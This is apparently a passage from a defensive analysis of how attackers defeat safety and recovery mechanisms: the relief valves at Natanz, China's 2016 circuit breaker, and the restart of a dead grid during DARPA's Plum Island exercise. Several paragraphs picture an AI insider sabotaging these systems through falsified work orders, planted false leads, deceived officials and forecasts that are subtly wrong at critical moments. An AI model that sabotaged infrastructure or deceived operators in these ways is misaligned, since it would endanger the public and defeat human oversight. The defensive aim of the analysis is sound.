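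Adding protections can make this problem worse. If a plant installs a second safety system of a different design, and either system can stop the process alone, an attacker must defeat both to cause an explosion but only needs to compromise the weaker one to force a shutdown. Requiring both systems to agree before a shutdown would make false shutdowns harder to cause but explosions easier, which is worse wherever a missed shutdown can kill people. A better response is to accept the occasional false shutdown and make the restart faster, for example by keeping trusted copies of the controllers' programs and independent instruments that can show whether the process was ever in danger, though restarting too quickly would repeat the mistake of June 2017.

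### What a relief valve would have done

Mechanical relief valves and rupture discs have no software, so an attacker who controls every computer in the plant cannot use those computers to keep them closed. A spring holds a relief valve shut until the pressure exceeds the spring's force. The valve then opens and releases some of the contents, usually into a pipe leading somewhere safe. A rupture disc does the same job with a thin plate that bursts.

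The cascades at Natanz had a set of valves that Symantec took for shut-offs between stages, but the Langner Group identified them as overpressure relief valves. A sensor and an electronic controller operated them, so the malware could keep them shut. Purely mechanical valves, set to open below the pressure that damages a rotor, would have released the gas regardless of what the controllers did, which would probably have defeated the main part of the attack.

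They would have been hard to build. The centrifuges worked at close to a vacuum, so a valve would have had to respond to tiny differences in pressure. For illustration, a rise of 5 millibars (500 pascals) on a valve 10 square centimetres in area produces a force of

$$500 \times 0.001 = 0.5 \text{ newtons},$$

about the weight of an egg. A spring weak enough to give way to that would also have to hold a tight seal for years against a corrosive gas.

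Relief valves on the stage piping would also have left some of the centrifuges exposed. The Institute for Science and International Security suggests that gas trapped inside the 110 isolated centrifuges could have overheated and damaged them. Relief valves on the piping could not have released that gas, because the centrifuges' isolation valves were closed. They also would not have stopped the 2009 attack, which raised the speed of the rotors by about a third for 15 minutes at a time. Stopping that attack would have required a separate speed limit, built into the power supply, that no command could change. Each mechanical device protects against one physical danger, so an attacker who knows which devices a plant has will look for a danger they don't cover.

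A mechanical gauge on the pipes could have shown the pressure rising while the control room screens looked normal, provided that someone was there to read it. Langner thinks staff could have heard the later attack, since at one point it slowed whole cascades almost to a standstill and then sped them up again. They may have missed it because they wore ear protection.

The public accounts of Petro Rabigh do not describe its relief valves, but a refinery of that kind would normally have many. If the attackers had blocked the emergency shutdown and driven up the pressure in a vessel, the valves should have opened and sent the contents to a flare to burn, so the vessel would probably not have burst. Relief valves would have protected much less against a furnace filling with unburnt fuel, because an explosion can build up pressure faster than a valve can release it. This danger matters here because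 Idaho National Laboratory traces the August alarm to the controller that managed the plant's burners. A closer equivalent of the relief valve for a furnace is a mechanical pressure switch wired directly to the fuel valve, which cuts off the fuel when the fuel pressure leaves a safe range.

None of these devices would have prevented the shutdowns, and an attacker could use some of them to cause one by raising the pressure until a relief valve opened. But they would have limited what the attacker could achieve beyond a shutdown. An AI system also couldn't change their settings directly, because someone has to adjust a spring or replace a disc by hand. An AI insider could still put a wrong pressure into a work order or remove an overdue inspection from the schedule, so a plant that relies on mechanical protection should keep a separate paper record of the correct pressures and inspection dates.

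## China 2016: a market circuit breaker that traders anticipated

The attackers in Ukraine, Iran and Saudi Arabia had to break into networks before they could interfere with a recovery mechanism. In January 2016, Chinese investors defeated a market circuit breaker just by selling shares. The circuit breaker was a rule that halted trading after prices fell by a set amount, and everyone knew exactly what that amount was.

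### Two early closures in four days

After stock prices fell steeply in 2015, China's securities regulator introduced a circuit breaker that took effect on 4 January 2016, the first trading day of the year. If the CSI 300, an index of 300 major Chinese stocks, moved 5 percent from the previous day's close, trading stopped for 15 minutes. A 7 percent move stopped trading for the rest of the day. The rule covered rises as well as falls, according to the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT 2016).

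Prices began to fall as soon as the market opened on 4 January. CFA Institute's *China’s Circuit Breaker* (2016) puts the first halt at about 1:13 p.m. After trading resumed, the index reached the second limit in seven minutes, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016), and the market closed almost an hour and a half early. The first 5 percent drop had taken about 133 minutes of trading, excluding the lunch break, so the last 2 percent came more than seven times as fast. Some of the selling was probably a backlog of orders from the halt, but Bloomberg also describes investors rushing to sell before the full-day closure locked them in.

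The next day the regulator defended the rule and said the market needed time to adapt, according to Shine's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated markets plunge*. On 7 January the index hit both limits again. Trading lasted 14 minutes, or 29 including the halt, reportedly the shortest trading day ever recorded in China (World Economic Forum, *What just happened to China’s stock markets?*, 2016). The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Its spokesman said the circuit breaker was not the main reason for the slump, but that its negative effect had "outweighed its positive effect", according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016).

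He was probably right about the slump. A ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire, and some analysts expected them to sell more than 1 trillion yuan of shares, according to Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017). Prices might well have fallen without a circuit breaker, though perhaps not so fast. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied both days and found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed prices from adjusting to new information.

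The case is closest to exploitation, but the sellers seem to have wanted only to get out of the market, and none of them needed to want it closed.

### Why the price speeds up near the limit

Suppose the index has fallen 4 percent and the market will close if the fall reaches 5 percent. An investor who had planned to sell later in the day now risks being unable to sell, so he sells immediately. That sale pushes the index down a little, closer to the limit, which worries the next investor. Economists call this the magnet effect. It can happen without false information or irrational panic, because selling early is sensible for anyone who expects others to do it.

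*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) gave an early mathematical account of how traders respond to the prospect of a halt. The traders in its model have to trade, for reasons such as needing cash, and can choose only when. The prospect of a halt makes them trade earlier, when there are fewer buyers to absorb the sales, so prices move more. Under a rule that halts both a large market and a smaller one, traders move to the smaller market, which becomes more volatile while the large one becomes calmer, so a regulator who watched only the large market might think the rule had worked.

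Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, found a magnet effect without assuming that anyone is forced to trade. In their model, optimists and pessimists disagree about how fast dividends will grow. The optimists borrow to buy extra shares, which is reasonable while they can sell at any moment. Once the market closes, they can't sell, and a further fall could leave them unable to repay. They therefore sell the extra shares before the closure, and the price falls until the pessimists are willing to hold them. The price mostly reflects the optimists' view at first, but as it nears the limit it comes to reflect only the pessimists' view, however few pessimists there are.

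In the paper's main example, the market closes after a 5 percent fall and the optimists start with 90 percent of the wealth. Volatility, the typical size of price moves, is normally about 3 percent a day. It rises to 6 percent if the price reaches the limit a quarter of the way through the day, but only to 4.5 percent if the price gets there three-quarters of the way through, because the closure would be shorter.

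A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If the price moves at random with daily volatility $\sigma$, the chance that it falls by a further $b$ within a fraction $h$ of the trading day is about

$$P = 2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{b}{\sigma\sqrt{h}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take a price 1 percentage point above the limit and the next 30 minutes of a four-hour trading day, so that $h = 1/8$. With volatility at 3 percent, the chance of reaching the limit is about 35 percent. If fear of the closure raises volatility to an average of 4.5 percent over that half hour, the chance is about 53 percent.

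Chen and colleagues warn that a regulator who sets the limit using prices from before the circuit breaker existed will underestimate how often it will trip. Traders, unlike accidental faults, react to the protection.

The effect depends heavily on the assumptions. The main model allows prices to fall by any amount in any period, so the optimists have to repay everything before the closure. Chen and colleagues also tried limiting the falls. The effect survived when the optimists started with 30 or 60 percent of the wealth. At 90 percent, the share in the main example, it reversed, and the circuit breaker raised prices and calmed the market. The doubling of volatility therefore illustrates how the mechanism could work, but is poor evidence of how strong it was in China.

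*Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) suggests another reason why a tight limit can backfire. In its model, some investors sell early in case a rush to sell comes later. They lose money if the rush never comes, but a tight limit caps that loss, which makes selling early more attractive. Bongaerts et al. find that this is most harmful when a later rush is unlikely but possible, and they consider the Chinese failure consistent with that result. When a later rush is fairly likely, however, a tight limit is the better choice because it stops a great deal of wasteful early selling.

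### American halts in 1997 and 2020

The United States introduced market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. Before 2020 they had halted the market on only one day, 27 October 1997, when events unfolded much as they later did in China. Trading halted at 2:36 p.m. after the Dow Jones index fell 350 points, about 4.5 percent. The market reopened at 3:06, reached the second limit of 550 points by 3:30 and closed early.

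The four US trading halts of March 2020 went better than China's. The World Economic Forum's *Mad March* (2020) lists them on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, each after the S&P 500 fell 7 percent. The index never reached the second limit. It closed down 7.6 percent on 9 March and 9.5 percent on 12 March, and Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020) suggests that the halts may have slowed the decline.

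| | First halt | Closure for the day | After the first halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, October 1997 | about 4.5%, 30 minutes | about 7% | closed 24 minutes after reopening |
| China, 4 January 2016 | 5%, 15 minutes | 7% | closed 7 minutes after reopening |
| US, March 2020 | 7%, 15 minutes | 20%, after a second halt at 13% | never reached the second limit |

Two studies of trading around the March 2020 halts are broadly favourable. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, a study from the stock exchanges' industry body, found that selling pressure eased and trading became cheaper after the halts, and that traders held back from aggressive trading just before them, the opposite of a magnet effect. The exchanges run the circuit breakers, so they have an interest in that result, but *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reached a similar conclusion. It found more volatility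 immediately after reopening, but also more buying of the stocks that had fallen furthest.

The finished version of the "dark side" paper, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), suggests the opposite. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, they examined trading from 2013 to 2020 in S&P 500 futures, contracts that follow the index. Volatility and trading volume rose as the market approached a limit, and volatility rose faster close to it. This matches their model, but volatility tends to rise in any steep fall, so it is hard to tell how much the limit added. Chen told Vereckey that he saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" in March 2020 and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts. Supporters of the halts treat the same calm as evidence that they worked, and four halts in one crisis are too few to show which view is right.

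The differences in design could explain why China did worse. After the first halt in China, a further fall of 2 percentage points would lock investors in until the next day. In the United States, the market would have had to fall another 13 points, so the long closure that Chen's model depends on was unlikely. Traders also had little time to anticipate some of the US halts. Ponczek and Hajric (2020), in *Market-wide stock trading halts 15 minutes after S&P 500 falls 7%*, report that the first came at 9:34 a.m., four minutes after the market opened, and two others came within the opening hour. On 4 January 2016, Chinese investors had all morning to watch the index fall towards the limit.

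Short halts can still distort prices. In *Breaking news*, Winkelmann and Yao (2026) studied halts in S&P 500 futures triggered by economic announcements and found that prices tended to overshoot the level the news justified.

### Steering a public trigger

Anyone who can move the quantity that a public, automatic trigger measures can influence when it acts. In a stock market that quantity is the price, and every sale moves it slightly. A large sale would normally be an expensive way to cause harm, but the magnet effect could make it cheaper. Suppose that each percentage point of decline frightens others into selling enough to cause another half point. An attacker who pushes the index down by $s$ then causes a total fall of

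$$s + \tfrac{1}{2}s + \tfrac{1}{4}s + \dots = 2s.$$

If the index is 1 point above the limit, the attacker has to cause only half a point of the fall. Other investors, trading with their own money and doing nothing wrong, cause the rest.

A trader can also keep the price from reaching the trigger. In *The ex ante effects of trade halting rules on informed trading strategies*, Subrahmanyam (1997) modelled traders with private information who reduce their trades to avoid causing a halt. Trading then becomes more expensive for small investors, even though the circuit breaker is never triggered.

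Circuit breakers work better against accidents. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulated a market in which mistaken orders drove prices down, and found that a circuit breaker limited the fall. A trader who types an extra zero by mistake isn't reacting to the circuit breaker. Subrahmanyam (2012), in *Harmonized circuit breakers*, similarly thinks a faulty trading program is unlikely to cause a magnet effect, because nobody expects the fault and so nobody sells in advance.

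That argument would not apply to a program that planned around the limits. The evidence on automated trading that Subrahmanyam reviews is mixed and predates modern AI systems. Many studies found that trading programs make markets work better. One found that their trades resemble one another more than human trades do, so many programs might rush to sell at once. An AI system trained to avoid losses could learn to sell ahead of a halt, as the Chinese investors did, even without a hostile aim, but none of these studies tested such a system.

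### Wider limits, human judgement and chance

Wider limits are the simplest remedy. Chen recommends basing them on a market's normal volatility, which would have given China a wider band than the United States. By the formula above, a market with a daily volatility of 3 percent and no magnet effect would fall by 5 percent at some point on about one day in 10, by 7 percent on one day in 50, and by 10 percent on roughly one day in 1,200. An attacker would also have to spend more to push the market to a wider limit.

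The drawback of a wide limit is that it may not trip in a real emergency. US regulators widened the first limit to 10 percent after 1997, and the circuit breaker did not trip in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow fell 9.2 percent. IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1* (2020) says the consensus afterwards was that a halt would have been better, and regulators narrowed the limit to 7 percent.

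Instead, a person could decide when to halt trading. Subrahmanyam argues in *Stock market circuit breakers*, a review for the British government, that officials can consider more than the size of a fall, and that traders find their decisions harder to anticipate. But investors may suspect officials of acting arbitrarily or to protect friends. Zechman found some basis for this suspicion in *Why can't I trade?*, which examined how exchanges used their discretion to halt individual stocks between 2012 and 2015. The halts partly reflected the preferences of the exchanges' constituents. An attacker could also deceive the official who makes the decision, and an AI system that advised the official would be well placed to do so.

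A regulator could keep the trigger automatic but make it random, for example by drawing a secret limit between 5 and 9 percent each morning. Traders could no longer plan to sell just before the halt, and an attacker would not know how much selling would trigger it. But nervous investors might start selling before the market had fallen 5 percent, so the magnet effect would begin earlier rather than disappear. The limit would be too tight on some days and too loose on others, and people caught by a halt at 5.1 percent would want proof that the limit had been drawn at random. Intruders would also have a reason to steal the limit, which they do not have when the rule is public. Randomising the length of the halt instead would avoid some of these problems, but investors who fear being locked in may fear an unknown delay even more.

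Other remedies change what the trigger measures. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2019) found that a trigger based on volatility weakens the magnet effect. But investors would find it harder to follow, and a determined attacker can create volatility too. Subrahmanyam suggests requiring large falls on more than one exchange, so that one strange trade cannot halt all trading. An attacker would then have to move several prices at once, but the mechanism would also be more likely to fail to act when it should, as with two safety controllers that must agree before a shutdown.

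### Limits of the comparison with physical systems

Moser (1990), in *Circuit breakers*, traces the name to the electrical switch that cuts off activity beyond a system's capacity. He adds that a halt pushes trading into markets still open, much as opening one line's breaker pushes current onto neighbouring lines.

The magnet effect could occur among electricity customers, but not in the equipment, because current does not rise in anticipation of a relay tripping. If a utility announced that it would cut power at 6 p.m., customers might charge cars and heat their homes at 5, and the extra demand could bring the cut forward.

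An attacker who controlled enough generators or large electrical loads could also steer a power grid's frequency towards the level at which automatic load shedding begins. Automatic triggers for separating a grid could have the same weakness. But moving the frequency of a large grid takes control of a great deal of equipment, while anyone with money can sell shares. It is easier to falsify the measurement, as Stuxnet did at Natanz, but that requires a break-in.

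Some of the market remedies would not work on a grid. Engineers cannot set a relay's limit at random, because it depends on the current the line can safely carry, and no official could decide whether to trip a relay within a fraction of a second. Requiring several independent measurements to agree is more practical, provided that an attacker cannot falsify them all from the same computer. Physical systems are also harder to repair by changing the rules. China's regulator could withdraw its circuit breaker overnight because a stock market can trade without one, but a grid operator who discovered that someone was manipulating the relays would have to keep them in service while looking for a fix.

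## The Plum Island exercise: restarting a dead grid under attack

After a power grid collapses, its operators have to restart it piece by piece, and an attacker who is still inside their computers can interfere at every step. In November 2018, DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, had utility staff attempt such a restart on a small isolated grid on Plum Island, off the tip of Long Island, while a team of hackers tried to stop them.

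### From one generator to a working grid

Most power stations need electricity for their own pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. *Grid planners put 'black start' technology to the test* (Sobczak, 2018) quotes Gary Seifert, an engineer who helped build the Plum Island grid, as saying that any generator bigger than 30 or 40 megawatts needs a smaller one to start it. In a black start, that first unit might be a small hydro plant or a diesel generator with a battery.

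Crews first open the breakers around this generator, because the demand of a whole city would stall it. They then close a few of them to make a cranking path, an isolated route of lines and substations that leads to the next power station. Operators energise the route one section at a time, since a long line with nothing connected to it raises the voltage. Once power reaches the second station, its staff can start the pumps and then the larger generator.

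Generators also run badly with almost no load, so operators connect customers in small blocks and raise the output to match. Each block takes more than its usual power at first because its appliances all start at once. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience of Three-phase Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration under Sparse Adversarial Attack*, model the demand as

$$P(t) = P_0\left(1 + a\,e^{-t/\tau}\right),$$

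where $P_0$ is the normal demand, $t$ the time since reconnection, $a$ the size of the surge and $\tau$ the time it takes to fade. For homes reconnected in the morning they use $a = 1.33$ and $\tau = 11.5$ minutes. A neighbourhood that normally needs 1 megawatt would then take 2.33 megawatts at first and about 1.1 megawatts half an hour later. An operator with 2 megawatts to spare could supply it comfortably for the rest of the day but can't reconnect it in one go.

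Several islands usually grow at the same time. To join two of them, operators match their voltages and frequencies and close a breaker when the two alternating voltages rise and fall together. If they close it at the wrong moment, the jolt can trip generators in both islands.

### Why an early island is fragile

When demand exceeds generation, the missing energy comes out of the spinning generators, which slow down. The frequency $f$ falls at an initial rate of about

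$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2HS},$$

where $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $\Delta P$ the shortfall, $S$ the capacity of the running generators, and $H$ the number of seconds for which their stored motion could supply full output. Take a 60-hertz grid with $H$ of 4 seconds and a sudden shortfall of 10 megawatts. If 30,000 megawatts of generators are running, the frequency falls by 0.0025 hertz per second, and nobody notices. With only 100 megawatts running, it falls by 0.75 hertz per second, and is half a hertz low after about two-thirds of a second. That is roughly where US utilities begin to shed load automatically. If the frequency keeps falling, the generators disconnect to protect themselves and the island goes dead.

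The operators then return to the first generator. Suppose that a restart needs $n$ steps in a row, and that each succeeds with probability $p$ or else collapses everything so far. The expected number of steps is

$$E = \frac{1-p^n}{(1-p)\,p^n}.$$

In an invented example, a grid restart has 12 steps of an hour each, and any failure sends operators back to the first step. If no step fails, the restart takes 12 hours. The average rises to 17 hours if one step in 20 fails, 68 hours if one in five fails, and almost 10 days if three in ten fail. Hackers could therefore prolong a blackout without permanently breaking anything. Bloomberg Businessweek's *What Happens When Russian Hackers Come for the Electrical Grid* reports that DARPA wanted to simulate this scenario, in which hackers who stay in the system could turn a blackout of hours into one of weeks.

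Separate islands limit the loss. If operators build three islands of four steps each, one after another, and a collapse affects only the island where it happens, the average restart time when one step in five fails drops from 68 hours to about 22. An attack does the most damage when the restart is nearly complete, so an attacker who understands this would wait until the operators had joined the islands and then try to bring down all three at once. During one Plum Island drill, the grid went down again moments after the defenders restored it, though the hackers may or may not have chosen that moment deliberately.

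### Two mock utilities and a derelict laboratory

The exercise was part of a DARPA programme called RADICS (Rapid Attack Detection, Isolation and Characterization Systems). The programme cost $118 million over five years, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. T&D World's *Situational Awareness for Black Start Recovery* (2020) explains that the programme's researchers assumed an attack had already succeeded and developed tools for the aftermath. Some tools showed which parts of the grid still worked, some isolated healthy networks from infected ones, and others diagnosed the malware.

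Defense One's *Pentagon Researchers Test 'Worst-Case Scenario' Attack on US Power Grid* gives the fullest account of the exercise, which ran from 1 to 7 November and involved more than 100 people. In the scenario, the region had been without power for a month, long enough to drain the backup batteries at power stations and substations. Grid operators from real utilities ran two fictional ones, Utility A and Utility B, each with its own control centre. They had a live 13.2-kilovolt network and, according to CyberScoop's *Mock grid, real threats*, 40 or 50 breakers, some of which were compromised.

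The US energy secretary ordered Utility B to keep power on at one building, a derelict laboratory, no matter what. The organisers had put inflatable tube figures on it, like those at car dealerships, which moved when the fans under them had power. The operators could therefore see from a distance whether the building was live, and no hacker could falsify the signal.

### What happened during the seven days

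Utility B started from the assumption that it couldn't trust its computers. Sobczak reports that it sent workers to flip the switches by hand, as Ukrainian crews had done in 2015, and that this restored power to the building and the substation that fed it. Meanwhile, Utility A had to build a cranking path to Utility B to give the building a second source of power. By the sixth day, operators had synchronised the two utilities but were still struggling to keep the combined grid stable.

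The researchers lost an entire day pursuing what they believed was an attack but turned out to be an ordinary anomaly in the grid. Walter Weiss, who managed RADICS, said that researchers stuck on an island like this were "going to get pretty paranoid". Rain also delayed the work by grounding a balloon designed to detect from the air where power was flowing, and specialists who had to repair a tool in person waited an hour or two for the ferry. Weiss expected waits of days in a real blackout, when a few experts would have to cover many sites.

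On the sixth afternoon, the attackers released a program that erased data, and the defenders had to rebuild much of their network configuration. An attack also knocked out Utility B. The operators' only remaining option was to bring power from Utility A to the building, substation by substation, while Utility A was also under attack. They got power to the building by the end of the seventh day.

This success is weak evidence that a real restart would succeed. The attackers increased the difficulty whenever the defenders were doing well, and they had prepared about ten days of attacks for a seven-day exercise. Defense One concludes that the operators were almost certain to reach their goal by a narrow margin. The exercise is better evidence of what can slow a restart, because nobody had planned the false alarm that delayed the operators.

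### The cost of not trusting the equipment

Weiss said that a cyberattack can make the grid behave unexpectedly or "make the grid not tell you the truth". DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) gives his example of a substation that appears to have power when it has none. Nobody goes to restore it because nobody knows it is down. In the drills, hackers made open breakers appear closed to operators, or closed ones appear open. They also dimmed the screen on one device, and crews wasted time diagnosing equipment they thought was dead. Dimming the screen took little technical skill, and it would undermine the quickest way to check a relay, which is to look at its display.

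T&D World explains that even a cleaned component can be reinfected almost as soon as it is connected to one that is still infected. The defenders therefore had to clean each substation before connecting it to the rest, and one missed device could undo the work. Brian Lynn, a trainer at the US grid operator PJM who advised DARPA, compared this to repairing hurricane damage "while it's still on top of you".

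A rough calculation shows how much time false alarms can take. Suppose that a grid has 50 breakers, that an attacker has tampered with two, and that a test catches both but also wrongly flags a tenth of the healthy ones. The test then raises about seven alarms, of which five are false. If one team of specialists needs three hours to check each alarm, it spends about 20 hours on them, more than 14 of those on healthy breakers. If the attacker has tampered with none, the test still flags five breakers, and the team spends 15 hours confirming that they are healthy.

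An attacker can exploit this by planting false leads, and an AI system could produce hundreds that differ enough to need separate investigation. None of the exercises tested this, but skilled people on Plum Island lost a day to a false lead that nobody had planted.

Several RADICS tools ignored the grid's suspect digital signals and tested physical quantities directly. One system checked for voltage on the far side of a breaker to tell whether the breaker had really opened. Craig Miller writes in T&D World that it gave an accurate picture in every exercise up to then, though he was chief scientist of the association that developed it. A separate DARPA programme built a sensor that monitors a controller's radio emissions and raises an alarm when they no longer match those of its normal software. The first version was too fragile and its warnings too uncertain for live use, and the team had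 a reliable one only by the last exercise. The sensor would also be harder to trust than a voltage tester, because it depends on machine learning and operators would be relying on another computer.

### Limits of the exercises

The real US grid is vastly larger than the one on Plum Island, which had one important building. Operators there never had to reconnect a city whose heaters all started at once. DARPA says engineers who lose their control systems would spend weeks modeling tens of thousands of points on the grid by hand, often from incomplete data. The 2018 exercise also had no matching restart without attackers, so it's unclear how much of the week was due to the attacks.

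The human attackers were there to test tools and train defenders, and they eased off when that helped. Participants also went back to hotels on Long Island each evening, whereas an AI could keep attacking overnight. But the exercise was generous to the attackers in one respect, because after a month without power, an AI system running elsewhere might have no connection through which to follow the restart.

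DARPA held seven exercises in all. The last, in October 2020, had three mock utilities, and staff from real utilities and the National Guard operated the tools without relying on the researchers. The US Department of Energy has continued on the island with its Liberty Eclipse exercise, which has been full-scale since 2022. *DOE trains utilities, protection teams to defend the grid on Plum Island* (Huffman, 2026) describes a five-day event with more than 300 people on site and three defending teams. The attacks ranged from noisy, unskilled ones to a stealthy compromise designed to produce specific effects on the grid.

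The published results concern teamwork more than recovery. *Does practice make perfect?* (Culler, 2024) lists no restoration times. It reports that security staff detected intruders in the operational technology but did not know what the intrusion meant for the grid or how to warn the people running it. In another case, defenders knew attackers had disabled a device but could not work out how. The organisers gave the attackers some passwords in advance so that they could show a complete attack in a few days. Some participants considered this cheating, and some changed the passwords, which broke the rules but would be the right response in a real attack.

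The U.S. Department of Energy's *Liberty Eclipse* describes a "human-based adversary" and a no-fault setting in which attackers and defenders discuss what each of them did. This is a sensible way to train people, but it doesn't show how long a restart would take against an attacker trying to stop it. GridEx, the larger North American exercise, doesn't show this either. According to E&E News' *DOE to vet grid’s ability to reboot after a cyberattack*, its organisers tested black start separately because including it would have kept participants from taking full part in the rest of the exercise.

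### Restarts without an attacker

Restoring power in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 showed how difficult a restart is even when nobody is interfering. Damian Cortinas, board chair of the European grid operators' association, said nothing in the findings indicated a cyberattack, The Sun reported. By 15:30, three hours after the collapse, Spain had eight islands running from black starts, according to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025). But some lines tripped repeatedly, and failed attempts left Portugal without a working black start for the first 3 hours and 38 minutes, almost a third of the time it took to restore its transmission grid.

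Spain and Portugal also had help, because they could draw power from France and Morocco. According to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, the recovery took up to 16 hours and was considered a masterstroke for an outage of that size. Even so, ENTSO-E made recommendations on black-start capability, testing, communication and reconnection.

The Iberian operators could treat a failed start as a technical problem and try again. After a cyberattack, they would have had to ask each time whether someone had caused the failure and whether their instruments were accurate. A generator that an intruder had stopped would also look much like one that had failed to start because of a technical fault, and operators under pressure to restore power might not investigate further.

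In the winter storm of February 2021, Texas came within minutes of a grid collapse that would have been harder to recover from than Spain's, according to three people who had reviewed the data and spoke to Bloomberg Businessweek. Nobody can check Stockton's estimate that a collapse there could have lasted for weeks, but it is plausible. Texas has only small connections to neighbouring grids, so it could not have restarted from outside as easily as Spain did, and the cold that had stopped its power stations would have persisted. If a restart without an attacker could take weeks, Spain's 16 hours is not a safe baseline for a restart under attack.

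### When the forecast is slightly wrong

Operators who restart a grid must predict how much power each block of customers will take, and utilities increasingly use AI models for this. Chao and colleagues simulated how manipulating those forecasts affects a restoration plan. They took a modified version of a standard test network with 123 connection points and divided it into four microgrids, which are small grids that can run on their own. The plan restored these in up to four stages, and the researchers falsified the forecasts for seven of the points.

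Tiny errors caused three of the four microgrids to fail. One plan expected demand of 2,822 kilowatts when actual demand was 2,844, a difference of 0.8 percent. The errors in the other two were 9 kilowatts in about 3,000 and 6 kilowatts in about 1,500. Yet the first of these microgrids had survived a 3 percent error one stage earlier, when the equipment that balanced supply and demand was still free to change its output. Later, limits on how quickly that output could change left too little flexibility to absorb even the smaller error.

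These results probably overstate the danger from an attacker. The simulation counted a plan as a failure if no solution met every limit exactly, but a real grid would tolerate a mismatch of a few kilowatts with a slight change in frequency. Chao and colleagues also assumed the forecasts would have been accurate without the attack. Nobody can predict demand after a blackout to within 1 percent, so a plan this tight would probably fail even without an attack. They recommend holding balancing capacity in reserve for the later stages and planning for uncertain demand, which would also help with ordinary forecasting errors.

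An AI insider that produced the forecasts could disrupt the restart without manipulating anyone's data, by being wrong by a few percent at the worst moment. No one could distinguish this from an ordinary mistake, but the error shows up on a frequency meter as soon as the block is connected. Operators who add small blocks and keep generation in reserve can correct it before the island collapses, though this makes the restart slower.

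### Black start without a trusted computer

The early part of a black start is the easiest to do by hand, provided that the equipment has manual controls.

| Step | How people could do it | Where software may still be needed |
|---|---|---|
| Start the first generator | Manual start of a diesel or small hydro unit | Digital engine and turbine controllers |
| Build the cranking path | Close breakers at each substation | Relays that protect the lines |
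| Add customers | Connect small blocks and watch a frequency meter | Demand forecasts and a view of the whole grid |
| Join two islands | Watch a dial that compares them and close the breaker by hand | Automatic synchronising equipment |
| Start a large power station | Only some of the work | Burner, turbine and safety controls |

According to T&D World, most breakers don't respond to remote commands once a technician at the substation has set them to local control. Crews can therefore keep an intruder from reopening breakers they have closed, but somebody still has to coordinate the crews by radio. People react too slowly to hold an island's frequency steady from second to second, but a mechanical governor can do this without software by using spinning weights to adjust the flow of fuel or water.

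The relays are harder to do without, because an island with no working relays could lose its only generator to a single fault. Older electromechanical relays contain no software, but most utilities have been replacing them with digital models. Crews would have to test the digital relays along the cranking path before relying on them.

Planning a restart requires a computer, but the computer doesn't have to be connected to the grid. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a program for RADICS that models the flow of power across a grid in seconds or minutes on an ordinary laptop. A utility could keep such a laptop switched off in a safe, along with printed plans for the most likely restarts. An attacker would then have to tamper with the laptop before the blackout. Operators would still need accurate data about which lines and generators had survived.

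Large power stations are the main obstacle. Staff cannot run their burners and turbines without digital controllers, so someone has to verify that those controllers are clean before the station can rejoin the grid. Until then, hand-run islands could supply hospitals and waterworks but not a whole region. How many they could supply depends on how many small, manually controlled generators the region has kept and whether they have enough fuel to last until the checks are finished.

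## Splitting the US grid into planned islands

Restarting a dead grid is much easier when a neighbouring region still has power. Stockton proposes keeping some regions running during an attack on the United States by splitting the grid into large islands. Utilities would draw the borders in advance and separate the islands if a collapse was about to spread or the government had warning of an attack. He has China in mind but expects many of his recommendations to help against other adversaries too.

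The continental US grid consists of three large networks, the Eastern, Western and Texas interconnections. Within each one, generators turn in step and regions constantly trade power, so a region that loses a power station can draw on the others. Transmission managers interviewed by Stockton were reluctant to give this up. One told him that "you always want as many interconnected systems as possible for resilience". Stockton agrees that this is almost always right. He proposes islands as a last resort, for when the connections start to spread the damage.

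### The accidental islands of 2003

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) estimates that the blackout of 14 August 2003 affected an area with 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand. Parts of the United States had no power for two days. At about 4:10:45 p.m., relays disconnected the last major lines joining the north-east to the rest of the Eastern Interconnection. Over the next few seconds, the isolated area broke into several smaller islands along borders that no operator had chosen.

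An island survives only if its generators can match what its customers use. In most of the islands that formed in the 2003 blackout, they could not. The north-east had been importing power, and when the lines opened, it was cut off from about 3,700 megawatts of the generation serving it. In the island around New York City, automatic load shedding disconnected more than 7,000 megawatts of demand, but the frequency still fell below 58 hertz. Protective systems then shut down generators, which widened the shortfall. About 84 percent of the generating units that stopped that day did so after the islands had formed. Some shut down in conditions that did not justify it, and others had protection settings that were not coordinated with the load shedding meant to keep them running.

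Two large islands kept running, and both started with more power than they needed. New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces had been exporting close to 600 megawatts to New York. Western New York had the large hydroelectric stations at Niagara and on the St. Lawrence. That island's frequency rose to 63.4 hertz, which shut down five nuclear units, but it stabilized with about half of its earlier demand still connected.

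Stockton attributes the survival of both islands to luck. That is a fair explanation of where their borders fell, but New England's operators also worked to keep their island running. They had every fast-starting generator running within about six minutes, and by 4:40 p.m. they had disconnected about 500 megawatts of customer load to prevent a voltage collapse. The western New York island later became the base for restoring power to New York and Ontario, which is good evidence that even one surviving island is worth having.

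### How quickly an island can fail

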